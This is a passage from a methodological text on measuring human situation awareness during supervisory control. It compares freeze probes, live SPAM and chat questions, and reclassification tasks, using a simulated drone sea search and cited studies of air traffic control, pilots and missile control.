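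Random stops would have given a better sample of the whole task. All three fixed stops came during a staged event on the walk between tables, so the scores may not reflect people's awareness when nothing unusual was happening. The fixed stops were also easier to anticipate. Nobody could learn the timing from earlier runs, but a person who had just answered questions about a passing car might start watching for the next surprise. The questions were fixed as well, and at both the second and third stops participants had to say which part of the room the robot would visit next. Researchers who need staged events could add some random stops at quiet moments, so that a surprise no longer signals that questions are coming.

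### When the mission cannot stop

In a live trial with real vehicles, a true freeze is usually impossible, and even attempting one may be dangerous. A walking robot can stand still for two minutes, but the sea-search drones could at best hover or circle, using up their batteries while the rafts drifted. Green, Armstrong and Mantua add that pauses spoil the realism that military operational tests are meant to provide. Testers can instead run simulator sessions as part of the trial, or hold an "excursion" of less than a day, in which some of the participants carry out a more tightly controlled mission. Testers know the ground truth of this mission and can pause it.

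Endsley thought it might be possible to question one pilot in flight while another took the controls, but urged extreme caution. A second drone supervisor could take over in the same way, although the first would miss two minutes of the mission. Endsley also described a study in which researchers filmed a nuclear control room, then showed the footage to other people, pausing the recordings to ask questions. This method doesn't disturb the operators, but it measures the awareness of viewers who have nothing to control, which may be quite different from the operators' own.

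Freezes are hard to use outside a simulator, so Festa and colleagues, including Endsley, looked for physiological signals that could replace them. Green and colleagues propose a simpler option for military tests, scoring the reports that soldiers already have to send to their commanders. Testers would measure how many known targets appeared in the reports, how accurate the reports were and how long they took. Nobody has yet validated this as a measure of awareness, but it needs no pause or extra questions. In the sea search, the researcher could compare the supervisor's radio reports about each contact with what it really was.

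## Asking while the mission runs

Because a live probe leaves the map visible, the supervisor can look up the answer. Most people will find it if they search, so the researcher has to record how long they take to answer as well as whether they are correct. The questions also compete with the mission for the supervisor's attention.

### Signal, question and answer

SPAM, the best-known live-probe method, came out of research on chess players and air traffic controllers. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, used it with twelve air traffic control instructors. The controller's telephone line rang, and the controller picked it up when ready. The experimenter then read out a question and timed how long the controller took to answer. Each 30-minute session had six questions, three about the present and three about the future, each with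 two possible answers. One question was which of two named aircraft was lower.

In the sea search the steps might run like this:

1. At minute 22 a tone sounds and "Ready for a question?" appears beside the map.
2. The supervisor finishes giving drone 4 an instruction, then clicks "yes" nine seconds after the tone.
3. The question appears: "Which areas, if any, have no drone searching them?" The map stays on and the drones keep moving.
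4. Four seconds later the supervisor selects "east".

The computer logs when the tone sounds, when the supervisor accepts the question and when they answer. It has to hide the question until the supervisor accepts, or people could look up the answer before accepting and then appear very quick. Some tones will go unaccepted, probably at the busiest moments. Researchers should report how many, since dropping them without comment would make the supervisors look better informed than they were.

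SPAM questions usually ask for a comparison instead of an exact value. *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing* (Strybel, Vu and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of asking which aircraft is higher, where SAGAT would ask for one aircraft's altitude. Comparisons are thought to be closer to how controllers picture traffic. For the drones, the question could be whether drone 1 or drone 3 has less battery left. Layout is harder to ask about in words. An undated guide, *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)*, notes that SAGAT can have people mark positions on a map instead.

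### What the two delays measure

Researchers use the delay before a supervisor accepts a question as a measure of workload, because a busy supervisor has to finish something else first. In Durso and colleagues' study, controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and about four more to answer the question. In Strybel and colleagues' experiment, pilots who took longer to accept tended to report a higher workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (r = 0.32, p = 0.02), but the relationship was modest and accounted for about a tenth of the variation.

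Priorities affect this delay too. Durso and colleagues found that the controllers who were slowest to pick up the phone had detected more of the errors staged in an earlier session. They suggest that these controllers were more reluctant to turn away from the traffic. A long delay may therefore come from a careful supervisor as well as an overloaded one.

The delay before the answer is meant to reflect awareness. It starts only after the supervisor has chosen to deal with the question, so it should depend less on how busy they were when the tone sounded. Suppose three supervisors get the question about uncovered areas. One already knows that the east is empty and answers in two seconds. Another doesn't remember but knows where to check, and takes five. The third believed that all four drones were searching, inspects each track in turn, and takes fifteen. All three answer "east", so scoring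 only accuracy would rate them as equally aware.

This is why accuracy in live probes tends to be close to its ceiling. The controllers Durso and colleagues tested answered correctly most of the time, especially when asked about the present. Even the complete beginners in *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) answered 87 percent of their yes/no questions correctly. The case for measuring response time goes back to an experiment in which chess experts, intermediate players and novices watched games played by computers. The time they took to answer correctly with the board in view separated the three groups better than their accuracy with the board hidden.

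Response times can be hard to interpret. Supervisors can answer quickly by guessing, so researchers usually analyse only the times of correct answers and tell participants that accuracy comes first. Supervisors also still have other work after they accept a question, because the drones are still flying. In the 2026 experiment, participants took longer to answer when they rated their workload higher. The undated guide raises a related objection, that quick answers may show spare capacity more than awareness. It responds that SPAM assumes awareness includes knowing where to find information.

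That reply is weaker when the question prompts the supervisor to look, as it does for the third supervisor here. A clearly labelled map also lets someone who has not been paying attention answer quickly. If a new map cuts answer times from six seconds to three, the researcher knows that people can find the information faster, but not whether they were keeping track of it before the question.

### Questions in the mission's own chat

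Researchers can send their questions as typed messages, which many military teams already exchange. According to *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), chat was a primary means of communication between US Navy ships during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A question from "headquarters" about how many targets remain looks like ordinary work to someone used to such requests, whereas a ringing phone or a box that reads "Ready for a question?" is obviously part of an experiment.

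Cummings chose chat because answering messages was already part of the job, so she expected the results to carry over better to real operations. Older ways of measuring workload, such as having people tap a rhythm or estimate time intervals while they work, add an artificial task. The chat software also records each question and reply. In the sea search, the coastguard might ask, "How many contacts are still unidentified?"

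Chat questions often come without a ready signal, so the researcher can measure only one delay. That delay includes reading and typing, and a long one could mean that the supervisor was busy, didn't notice the message, or had to search the map for the answer. Strybel and colleagues sent both a ready signal and the question through the cockpit's text-message window, which let them time the response to the signal separately from the answer. This looks a little less like ordinary work, but it is better if the researcher wants to interpret the times.

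### Cummings's missile experiment

Cummings tested 42 Navy participants on a simulator for the Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that controllers can redirect in flight. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map. The other had a chat box and a table for deciding which missile to redirect. Much of the time participants only had to monitor the missiles, but at intervals they had to redirect one quickly, following set rules and orders from their superiors.

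The awareness questions arrived in the chat box during both quiet and busy periods, among routine information and status reports from the missiles. Participants had to report, for example:

- when the last missile would hit a particular target
- how many missiles would have reached their targets by a given time
- how many targets did not have enough missiles assigned to them
- which missile they would send if a target had to be hit as soon as possible
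- how many targets had been destroyed.

Cummings measured workload by how long participants took to reply and awareness by whether their replies were correct. As expected, participants took longer to reply when they were retargeting rather than monitoring, when the scenario was more complex, and when they had more missiles to control. Accuracy, however, did not differ significantly between workload levels.

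Cummings also noticed that many participants answered every waiting chat question before turning to an urgent retargeting problem, although she had repeatedly told them that retargeting came first and that they should answer chat only when nothing else was happening. She had not planned to study this behavior.

Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still replying to a message ten seconds after being notified that a missile needed retargeting. Chatty participants had lower overall performance scores (r = −0.292, p = 0.008). The relationship remained in a regression that included the experiment's other main variables (beta = −0.218, p = 0.015). She described the analysis as exploratory because it was not part of the original design.

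Part of the relationship also follows from the definition of the performance score. The score included decision time, and someone who spends the first ten seconds of an emergency on chat will usually decide later. The p-value is also surprisingly low for 42 people. With one score per person, a correlation of this size would give a p-value of about 0.06, so the analysis probably counted more than one session per person. If it treated those sessions as independent, the evidence is weaker than it appears. Cummings saw the behaviour itself during the experiment as well as in the data, so neither point casts doubt on it.

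She offered two explanations for the lack of any difference in accuracy. The questions and their timing may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change in awareness. Alternatively, the chat may have caused some participants to lose awareness, which would have confounded the scores. A participant who abandons the missiles to work on a question may well get it right. Their accuracy would then not fall in busy periods, even though their control of the mission got worse.

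Awareness may also really have been the same at every workload level, or participants may have looked up the answers. A group working without the questions could have shown whether chat was doing harm. Timing the answers separately from the wait, as SPAM does, might have revealed differences that did not show up in accuracy.

### Whether live questions disturb the work

Cummings's participants had no ready signal to protect them from interruption. Durso, who developed SPAM, thought such a signal could keep the questions from adding to people's workload, but later studies suggest it only partly protects their performance.

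*The Effect of Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM) on Air Traffic Control*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University (Zhang, 2016), reviews earlier studies of whether asking questions during a task affects performance. In 2006, Durso and two colleagues had students with no experience guide aircraft through a simplified simulation, and found no significant difference in delays or errors between runs with and without questions. In 2008, Pierce and colleagues pointed out that all three performance measures had been slightly worse with questions, and repeated the comparison with more measures. They found that the questions significantly affected how quickly students took charge of new aircraft, how many commands they gave and how many aircraft they guided correctly.

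Pierce (2012) then looked at the seconds around each question, again with inexperienced students. According to Zhang, Pierce counted the students' commands in six seven-second periods, from 21 seconds before the ready signal to 21 seconds after it. Between 7 and 21 seconds after the signal, students gave fewer commands than at the same points in runs without questions. They also guided fewer aircraft correctly, although their workload ratings did not differ. The students controlled the aircraft with a mouse and heard the questions aloud, so the dip is unlikely to come from needing the same hand or the same part of the screen for both tasks.

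Zhang tested whether this also happened in a realistic simulator with people who had some training. Sixteen air traffic control students each directed 14 aircraft for 15 minutes with questions and for another 15 minutes without. Zhang balanced the order of the conditions and the choice of scenario across the group. Zhang asked four questions about three minutes apart, each after a ready signal. The command counts excluded the time students spent on the questions.

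| Measure | Without questions | With questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per run | 2.69 | 2.75 | 0.903 |
| Average time an aircraft spent in the sector (seconds) | 771.3 | 774.0 | 0.132 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 20 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 0.051 |
| Overall workload score | 48.2 | 53.5 | 0.069 |

Students also gave fewer commands in the run with questions (p = 0.026). Zhang interprets this as poorer performance caused by the questions and notes a visible drop just after the ready signal. But the pattern over time did not differ significantly between the two runs (p = 0.151), so the result doesn't establish that the drop followed the questions. Fewer commands are not necessarily worse if the aircraft arrive safely and on time. The workload figures suggest some extra effort, and sixteen people are too few to rule it out.

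Strybel and colleagues compared SPAM with SAGAT. Thirteen pilots flew simulated approaches to an airport while keeping a set distance behind another aircraft. Their speed varied more with SPAM, which asked questions every two minutes during the flight, than with SAGAT, which paused the simulation twice for a longer set of questions (p = 0.03). Steadier speed meant better performance, so the live questions seem to have interfered more. The experiment had no flights without questions, so it doesn't show how much either method disturbed the pilots. The result agrees with Chiappe and colleagues' finding that versions with a pause interfered least.

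The 2026 air traffic control paper tested whether some questions interfere more than others. Fifty psychology students with no experience of the job worked through a 16-minute scenario. One group received no questions. The other four received a call every two minutes with three yes/no questions about perception, comprehension, projection, or a mixture, depending on the group. The group without questions left the fewest conflicts between aircraft unresolved, and the group with projection questions left the most. Projection questions also took longest to answer, presumably because people had to work out where the aircraft were going.

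Everyone then did a second scenario with the mixed questions. The participants did not know that it was the first scenario rotated and flipped, with new aircraft names. The groups no longer differed significantly in conflicts. The group that had previously worked undisturbed reported a higher workload and left more conflicts unresolved, but the increase in conflicts was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

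The researchers also used this design to test for reactivity, a change in people's behaviour caused by the questions they are asked. If projection questions taught people to think ahead, the group asked them should have handled the second scenario better than the other groups, but it did not. Its members only continued to take longer to answer, as if still checking their answers carefully. The researchers conclude that SPAM is a poor way to train awareness but is acceptable for measuring it, because the interference is small and mostly short-lived. That is a generous reading of the first scenario, although they also cite two earlier studies that took account of expertise or automation and found no interference.

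Interruptions can affect awareness as well as performance. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, found that interruptions lowered the awareness of 44 new graduates preparing to become controllers. The experiment studied interruptions in general rather than SPAM, but a live probe is also an interruption. If a probe makes the supervisor miss a report, the next probe will measure a gap in awareness that the first one caused.

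Most of this evidence comes from students and beginners, who have little attention to spare. Experienced supervisors may cope better. But the dip in commands that Pierce found suggests that live questions may do harm even when people can put off answering them.

### Long, quiet missions

Drone supervisors often have too little to do. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, an MIT thesis advised by Cummings, Hart (2010) studied 30 people who each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for targets, tracked them, and destroyed hostile ones with the supervisor's approval. There were only four targets, and one became detectable each hour. Participants sat three to a room with food, magazines and internet access, and a camera recorded what they did.

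On average, they focused only on the interface 34 percent of the time, watched it while doing something else, such as eating or talking, 22 percent of the time, and ignored it the other 44 percent. The time they spent fully focused fell after the first hour and levelled off in the last two hours.

Hart measured situational awareness with two scores, both based on messages in a chat box. Chat accuracy was the percentage of correct answers to questions such as "How many targets have been found?" Prompted-search accuracy was the percentage of search tasks that participants put in the right place after a message asked for them. Clare's 2010 experiment, on the same MIT simulator, also scored chat accuracy.

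Participants who spent more of the mission working with the interface answered the chat questions less accurately (r = −0.498, p = 0.005). Hart found this surprising, since participants were busy for only 11.4 percent of the time on average, and suggests that boredom may have reduced their mental capacity. Or the more active participants may have had more to keep track of, because they tended to find targets sooner, although counting only four targets can't have been very hard. Because Hart tested many correlations and this result was so unexpected, it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

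In the prompted searches, people who responded faster were also more accurate (r = −0.801 between response time and accuracy, p < 0.001). People who did better at destroying hostile targets placed the searches less accurately (p = 0.035). Hart thought they neglected the search requests because they were absorbed in the hostile targets. Prompted searches measure whether someone carries out an instruction, so a low score may reflect priorities as well as awareness.

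Asking more questions would have given Hart a more precise measure, but it would also have ended the boredom. The mission's required tasks took up 1.87 percent of participants' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. A SPAM question every two minutes would add 120 questions. If participants took four seconds to answer each one, as Durso and colleagues' controllers did, they would spend eight minutes answering, not counting the time to notice and accept each signal. They would then spend more time on the questions than on the mission's required tasks. Hart cites the criticism that most studies of sustained attention present far more events than real work does, and kept the mission nearly empty for this reason.

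Even rare questions are hard to interpret in such a mission. The chat box played a tone and blinked until the participant clicked on it. Someone reading a book would hear the tone, look up, study the map and perhaps answer correctly, despite having known nothing about the mission a moment earlier. The delay before a participant accepts a question also no longer reliably indicates workload, because a person who takes a minute to respond may be busy talking to someone rather than overloaded.

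Researchers could ask one question at a varying time in each half hour, which would give eight answers per person and 240 from a group of 30. That is enough to compare the first hour with the last across the group, but not to judge any one person. Video like Hart's would show where each person's attention was just before the tone, so researchers could analyse answers from distracted and attentive moments separately.

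### Setting up a test

Questions can come more often in a busier mission. The studies above used intervals of two or three minutes, but people can easily anticipate regular intervals, a problem acknowledged in the 2026 paper about its own calls. In the 40-minute sea search, random gaps of three to six minutes would allow about eight questions. It is better to ask one question at a time. In the 2026 experiment, the third question in each call took the longest to answer, and people got it right less often than the first (84 percent against 89 percent).

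Researchers also have to decide whether to ask questions during emergencies. Cummings, whose purpose was to design better chat systems, reviews evidence that messages disrupt people least when they arrive between tasks, and that holding them until an important task is over reduces the harm. A researcher who delayed every question this way would never learn what supervisors know when mistakes matter most. One compromise is to ask during some urgent events but not during similar ones, then compare how well supervisors handle the events with and without questions.

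Cummings's experience shows that telling people to put the mission first is not enough. Practice runs should include a question that arrives at the same time as an urgent problem, so that the researcher can correct anyone who answers the question first. During the test, the log should record whether the supervisor dealt with the question or the problem first. If many people put the questions first, the questions have changed the mission in which their awareness was measured.

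A control run without questions shows how large that change is. Zhang's arrangement is a good model. Each person does one run with questions and one without, in different but equally difficult scenarios, and half the group starts with the questions. A test that compares two maps needs control runs with both. Answers probably take longer to find on the worse map, so the questions may disturb its users more and make the map look worse than it is. If the questions come by chat, the control run should keep the ordinary messages and remove only the questions.

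These methods could be most useful in live field tests, where a freeze is rarely possible. Green, Armstrong and Mantua recommend that tests of systems meant to improve awareness, such as command-and-control displays, measure awareness objectively and compare the new system with the one it replaces. Test staff acting as headquarters could send questions by radio or chat to crews using each system. They should ask only what a real headquarters might want to know, and a safety officer should be able to hold back a question if something goes wrong.

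Establishing the ground truth takes more preparation than in a simulator. Recorded flight data can show where the drones were and how much power they had left, but not whether a distant object was a raft or debris. The testers could put out their own rafts with position trackers, so they know what at least some of the contacts are. They should also note who answers each question, because in a shared control room a colleague may call out "the east" before the supervisor has looked at the map.

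## Designing a task in which ambiguous targets must be reclassified

Live questions take some of the supervisor's attention away from the drones. A reclassification task avoids this by scoring the labels that the supervisor changes as part of the job. A correct change is fairly good evidence that the supervisor took in the report, but a missing one is harder to interpret, because people can fail to relabel a contact for reasons that have little to do with awareness.

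### Testable responses

Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson set out the logic of such tasks in Garland and Endsley's volume. The experimenter stages an event that calls for a specific action. Someone aware of the event would take that action, and anyone else would have no reason to. They called this a testable response. The method works best with people who must follow set rules about what to do. For example, airline pilots who learn that another aircraft is still on the runway must abandon the landing and climb away, or "go around".

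The events should also be believable and cover the situations that matter most. The scoring has to allow for reactions that are weaker than expected, or different. The overheard-radio study that Pritchett and colleagues used as their example shows why. It tested how much pilots used what they overheard, at a time when US aviation authorities were planning digital messages that would go to one aircraft only. *Identification of Important "Party Line" Informational Elements* (Midkiff and Hansman, 1992) describes the study in full.

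Seven crews each flew three simulated flights. Midkiff and Hansman chose the nine staged events from those that pilots had rated as important in a survey. They scored each crew reaction from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant no sign of awareness. Scores of 2 to 4 meant increasing awareness without action, as when a crew discussed another plan. A score of 5 meant that the crew changed the aircraft's settings or path, or queried the controller.

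| What the crew could overhear | Not aware | Aware, no action | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrivals report dangerous wind changes near the runway | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Other circling aircraft receive long new delays | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| An aircraft ahead reports turbulence | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Another aircraft ignores an order to stop at a taxiway crossing | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The aircraft ahead is slow to leave the landing runway | 0 | 7 | 0 |
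| A crossing aircraft cannot see the crew's aircraft | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| The controller turns other aircraft towards the runway but forgets the crew's | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A light aircraft approaches while the crew is circling | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| An aircraft gets permission to cross the runway during the crew's take-off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Crews were aware in 45 of the 60 scored cases but acted in only 19. In the clearest example, all seven crews discussed a slow aircraft on the runway and prepared to go around, but none did so until the tower told them to. A researcher who counted only crews that went around on their own would have concluded that no crew had noticed the aircraft.

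Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff (1995), in *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications*, suggest reasons for this besides the pilots' reluctance to assume that a controller had made a mistake. Acting on a misunderstanding about traffic could have serious consequences, and the simulator had no collision-avoidance display that crews could use to check what they had heard. Crews acted most often when they were not busy and could act without involving the controller.

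The forgotten turn is a weaker example of awareness without action than Pritchett and colleagues made it seem. Midkiff and Hansman count five of six crews as aware in their table, but write in their text that none detected the missed turn. Those crews seem to have known only that they were in a line of arriving aircraft. Excluding these five cases, crews still took no action in 21 of the 40 cases in which they were aware. This inconsistency shows why researchers should decide beforehand exactly which fact a person must know to count as aware.

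Farley, Hansman and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Shared Information on Pilot-Controller Situation Awareness and Re-Route Negotiation*, treated inaction as a lack of awareness. Six pairs of one pilot and one air traffic controller dealt with storms and conflicting traffic in a simulator. Controllers responded to 50 percent of the weather events when only the pilot had a weather display, and to 94 percent when both had one. Pilots responded to none of the traffic events without a traffic display and to 56 percent with one. The displays increased responses, but perhaps partly by giving people the confidence to act on what they already suspected.

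### Five steps to a new label

Suppose that at minute 25 of the sea search a coastguard aircraft sends the message "Orange canopy on the water, two miles north of the wreck buoy." The object at that position is contact 5, which the map marks as "unknown". Supervisors learned in training that the missing rafts have orange canopies and that nothing else lost in the area does. To relabel the contact correctly, the supervisor has to:

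1. notice the message
2. match it to contact 5
3. infer that contact 5 is a raft
4. remember to change the label, if something else needs attention first
5. operate the label menu correctly.

A failure at any of these steps can leave contact 5 marked "unknown". The simulation log and a later question can help to show which step failed:

| Failed step | What happened | What the log shows | What the supervisor says later |
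|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor was watching drone 3 | Message never opened | Knows of no such report |
| Match | The supervisor took the report to be about contact 7 | Message opened, contact 7 selected | "Contact 7 is a raft" |
| Infer | The supervisor thought the canopy was a loose tarpaulin | Message opened, contact 5 selected, menu not used | "The report was about contact 5, but that's debris" |
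| Remember | The supervisor dealt with drone 3 first and then forgot | Message opened, menu not used | "Contact 5 is a raft, but I never changed it" |
| Operate | The supervisor chose "raft" but closed the menu without saving | Menu opened, no change saved | "Contact 5 is a raft, and I changed it" |

The first three failures leave the supervisor with a wrong picture of contact 5. In the other two, the supervisor knows what it is.

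Experimenters can't always tell these cases apart from the log alone. People can open a message without reading it, and a supervisor who has matched the report to the right contact may never click on that contact. Midkiff and Hansman had more evidence, because their crews were pairs of pilots who talked to each other. They used cockpit recordings, video, switch positions, flight paths and observers' notes. A lone drone supervisor may say nothing, so the later question matters more.

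That question has to come after the time allowed for relabelling, or it will remind the supervisor to relabel. But if it comes much later, a supervisor who understood the report at minute 25 may have forgotten it and would appear never to have understood it. A freeze probe at the deadline is a good compromise. It should begin with a general question, such as "Which contacts are rafts?", and only then ask what the coastguard aircraft reported and where. Asking about the orange canopy first would reveal most of the answer.

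The chain of steps also lowers scores more than one might expect. If a supervisor succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of a correct new label is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Suppose a redesigned map has an awkward label menu that people operate correctly only 80 percent of the time. The expected score falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 0.65, although supervisors understand the reports as well as before. Anyone comparing two maps should therefore use the same label menu with both, or first measure how often people operate each menu correctly when told exactly what to enter.

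### When the supervisor has read the report but doesn't believe it

The third step can fail even when the supervisor is paying full attention. Someone who has already decided that contact 5 is debris may read "orange canopy" and think of a tarpaulin. Jones and Endsley (2000), in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*, call this a representational error, in which people misinterpret new information because of what they already believe about the situation.

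Researchers used a realistic air traffic control simulation to test what kinds of information affect situational awareness. They based their predictions on the idea of a schema, a learned pattern of what usually goes together. As they predicted, information that was bizarre under a person's current schema affected awareness more than information irrelevant to that schema. They also expected something surprising to have more effect than the absence of something expected, but the results did not support this.

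In the sea search, a flashing lamp on a piece of "debris" would be bizarre, while a report about the water temperature would probably be irrelevant. A test that used only flashing lamps might overestimate how well supervisors correct their mistakes, because many real corrections depend on less striking evidence.

Experts can become more confident even when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) asked Army intelligence analysts which route an enemy would probably use to attack. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the design. Working in pairs, the analysts chose among three routes and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the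 other, and nine were neutral.

The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but gave it less weight than a supporting one. They often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate deception. A drone supervisor could similarly read every message and still fail to correct a wrong label.

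Cheikes and colleagues wanted to know whether people misread contrary evidence or only discount it. They gave 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis, three possible explanations for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship *Iowa*. The participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and rated how strongly each piece supported or contradicted each explanation, from −2 to +2. Their existing beliefs affected how much weight they gave the evidence, but not whether they saw it as supporting or contradicting an explanation.

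The experiment also tested a remedy by having half the participants rate each piece of evidence against all three explanations as they read it. This reduced the bias only among people without professional experience of analysis, even though participants worked by email and could take up to two hours. A supervisor watching four drones has much less time to reconsider, so may not benefit much from the remedy.

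These findings affect the wording of the later question. A supervisor may answer "a raft" when asked what the coastguard report suggested, and "debris" when asked what contact 5 is. The first answer alone would suggest that the supervisor had understood the situation, and the second alone that the supervisor had missed the report. Researchers need both answers to recognise a supervisor who understood the report but rejected it.

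### The order in which evidence arrives

The order in which evidence arrives can also change the conclusions people draw from it. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) tested Patriot air-defence missile officers in simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, changing the order of the same information changed how the officers identified aircraft and their decisions about engaging them.

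In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk on the Patriot research, Adelman reported that two-person teams showed the order effect, as individuals did. Earlier evidence had more influence on the officers' judgment when they could explain away the latest piece of information, and later evidence had more influence when they couldn't.

In principle, order shouldn't matter unless the sequence itself carries information. Suppose contact 5 is equally likely to be a raft or debris, so the odds are 1 to 1. An orange colour makes a raft four times as likely relative to debris, and a cold reading from a heat sensor makes it four times less likely. If the two clues are independent, the odds after both are

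1 × 4 × ¼ = 1,

whichever comes first. But a supervisor who hears about the colour first may settle on "raft" and explain the cold reading by supposing that the people are under cover. Another who gets the cold reading first may settle on "debris" and dismiss the orange object as a tarpaulin.

Neither supervisor has missed anything, and the evidence doesn't justify calling either of them wrong. Evidence like this shouldn't count toward a reclassification score unless a further report resolves the conflict. Researchers who want to study conflicting clues should present them in one order to half the supervisors and in the other order to the rest. The difference between the groups shows how much the order affected their decisions.

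### Choosing the contacts and writing the reports

The sea search has only four contacts to relabel, so one mistake lowers a supervisor's success rate by 25 percentage points. Adding more changes to the mission would give a finer score, but supervisors might start to expect a new label with every message. It is better to run several missions with a few changes in each.

The contacts that should stay the same reveal which people relabel indiscriminately. Suppose two of the four identified contacts are rafts and two are debris. A supervisor who marks all six unknowns as rafts gets two of the four changes right, which looks like moderate awareness. But the supervisor has also mislabeled the two pieces of debris and the two contacts that nobody has identified.

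At least one of the unidentified contacts should also appear in a report. If reports mention only contacts whose labels should change, a supervisor can learn to relabel every contact they mention. For contact 7, the coastguard aircraft might report "Bright object, lost in glare, could not identify." A supervisor who reads this carefully will leave the label unchanged.

Starting with a wrong label makes a harder test than starting with "unknown". Suppose the map shows contact 3 as debris from the beginning, and a later report shows that it is a raft. The supervisor now has to give up an existing belief. If supervisors correct contact 3 less often than they identify contact 5, although the two messages were equally clear and equally easy to notice, the reason may be that they believed the old label, or that the word "unknown" reminded them that contact 5 still needed attention. The later questions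 help to separate these explanations.

Reports can leave more or less for the supervisor to work out. "Contact 5 is a raft" tests little more than whether the supervisor reads messages and acts on them. With the report of an orange canopy, the supervisor must also match a position and apply a rule learned in training. If the wording is even vaguer, experts may disagree about the right label. Before their experiment, Cheikes and colleagues independently rated whether each item of evidence supported or contradicted an explanation, and discarded any item they disagreed on. The same check would work for these reports.

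The source of the information also matters, since pilots in the overheard-radio study often hesitated to act on what they heard. If the aim is to measure awareness, supervisors should know beforehand that they can rely on coastguard reports and may change labels without asking permission.

### Timing, reminders and deadlines

A report can arrive before or after a drone finds the object it describes. If it arrives afterwards, the object is already on the map and the supervisor can change its label at once. If it arrives first, there is nothing to relabel yet. Suppose a report at minute 10 mentions a drifting container lid near the western edge of the search area, and a drone finds contact 12 there at minute 18. The supervisor has to connect the new contact with a message from eight minutes earlier. This tests memory and message searching more heavily, so researchers who use both arrangements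 should analyse them separately.

Whether messages stay on screen also affects the results. A list of old reports lets a supervisor who missed one catch up during a quiet moment, so the final labels may be correct even though the supervisor misunderstood the situation for ten minutes. If messages disappear, supervisors have to remember them, and the task loses one of its advantages over freeze probes. Most real systems keep a record, so the test usually should too, and its log should show when each label changed. A flashing prompt to update a label is more of a problem, because supervisors can follow it without understanding the report.

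The deadline should leave enough time for someone who has understood the report to deal with more urgent work first. If it is very short, the task mainly measures how busy the supervisor was. In the overheard-radio study, none of the six crews noticed the aircraft that had permission to cross their runway while they were setting take-off power. Five of seven missed the approaching light aircraft while deciding whether to divert. Researchers may want to test awareness at such moments, but they should stage similar events at quiet times for comparison.

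Someone or something else may also remove the need to act. Farley and colleagues recorded a pilot's response as "ambiguous" if the controller had already warned the pilot about the other aircraft or steered the pilot away from it. They did the same for controllers when a pilot's request had prevented a conflict. In the sea search, a drone might fly over contact 5 and identify it automatically before the supervisor has time to respond. That case provides no evidence about the supervisor's awareness, so counting it as a success or a failure would distort the score.

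### Giving the label consequences

Supervisors can easily neglect a label that affects nothing else in the task. They have a reason to keep labels up to date if marking a contact as a raft sends a lifeboat to it and marking it as debris makes the drones ignore it. Relabeling a contact then also affects the mission, which is much of the argument for measuring actions.

But consequences can make people cautious. Suppose the supervisor believes that contact 5 is a raft with probability *p*, sending the lifeboat to debris has a cost of *F*, and leaving a raft unmarked has a cost of *M*. Marking it as a raft has the lower expected cost when

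p > F / (F + M).

If missing a raft is four times as bad as a false alarm, the supervisor should mark the contact once *p*, the probability that it is a raft, exceeds 0.2. If there is only one lifeboat and a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8. Two supervisors who are both 60 percent sure would be right to act differently if they weighed the errors in these two ways, even though their assessment of the contact is the same. Researchers should therefore tell every supervisor how bad each error is, and use reports clear enough that a supervisor who understands them will be well past the threshold.

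Consequences also make missions diverge. If one supervisor sends the lifeboat to contact 5 at minute 26 and another doesn't, they will face different situations at minute 30. Pritchett and colleagues had a similar problem with staged collisions, because a pilot who flew slightly slower than expected might never meet the other aircraft. Experimenters had traditionally solved this by steering the other aircraft by hand.

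Their automatic system used a script that responded to the pilot. The script could set another aircraft's route relative to the pilot's position, trigger an action on a cue, or change a flight plan partway through. The team tested it by varying the pilot's speed and position and by adding mistakes such as a missed turn. The planned events still occurred unless the pilot flew at the limits of performance.

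A sea-search script could likewise send the report about contact 5 two minutes after drone 3 turns for home, instead of always at minute 25. Every supervisor would then receive it in a similar situation. The script should not wait until the supervisor is looking at the message window, since that would remove much of what the task is meant to test.

### What the task gains by being part of the work

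Relabelling doesn't interrupt the supervisor's work, but the later questions do. Researchers can save those questions for the end of the mission, or ask them only in some missions to find out why labels are wrong.

The task does not have to test recall either, because the map and old messages can stay available. It also records what people do, which may differ from what they say they would do. In an autopilot study that Pritchett and colleagues cite, pilots' real-time reactions often differed significantly from the ones they described later, when they had time to think. A supervisor asked after the mission, "What would you do if a report identified contact 5 as a raft?" would almost always answer correctly.

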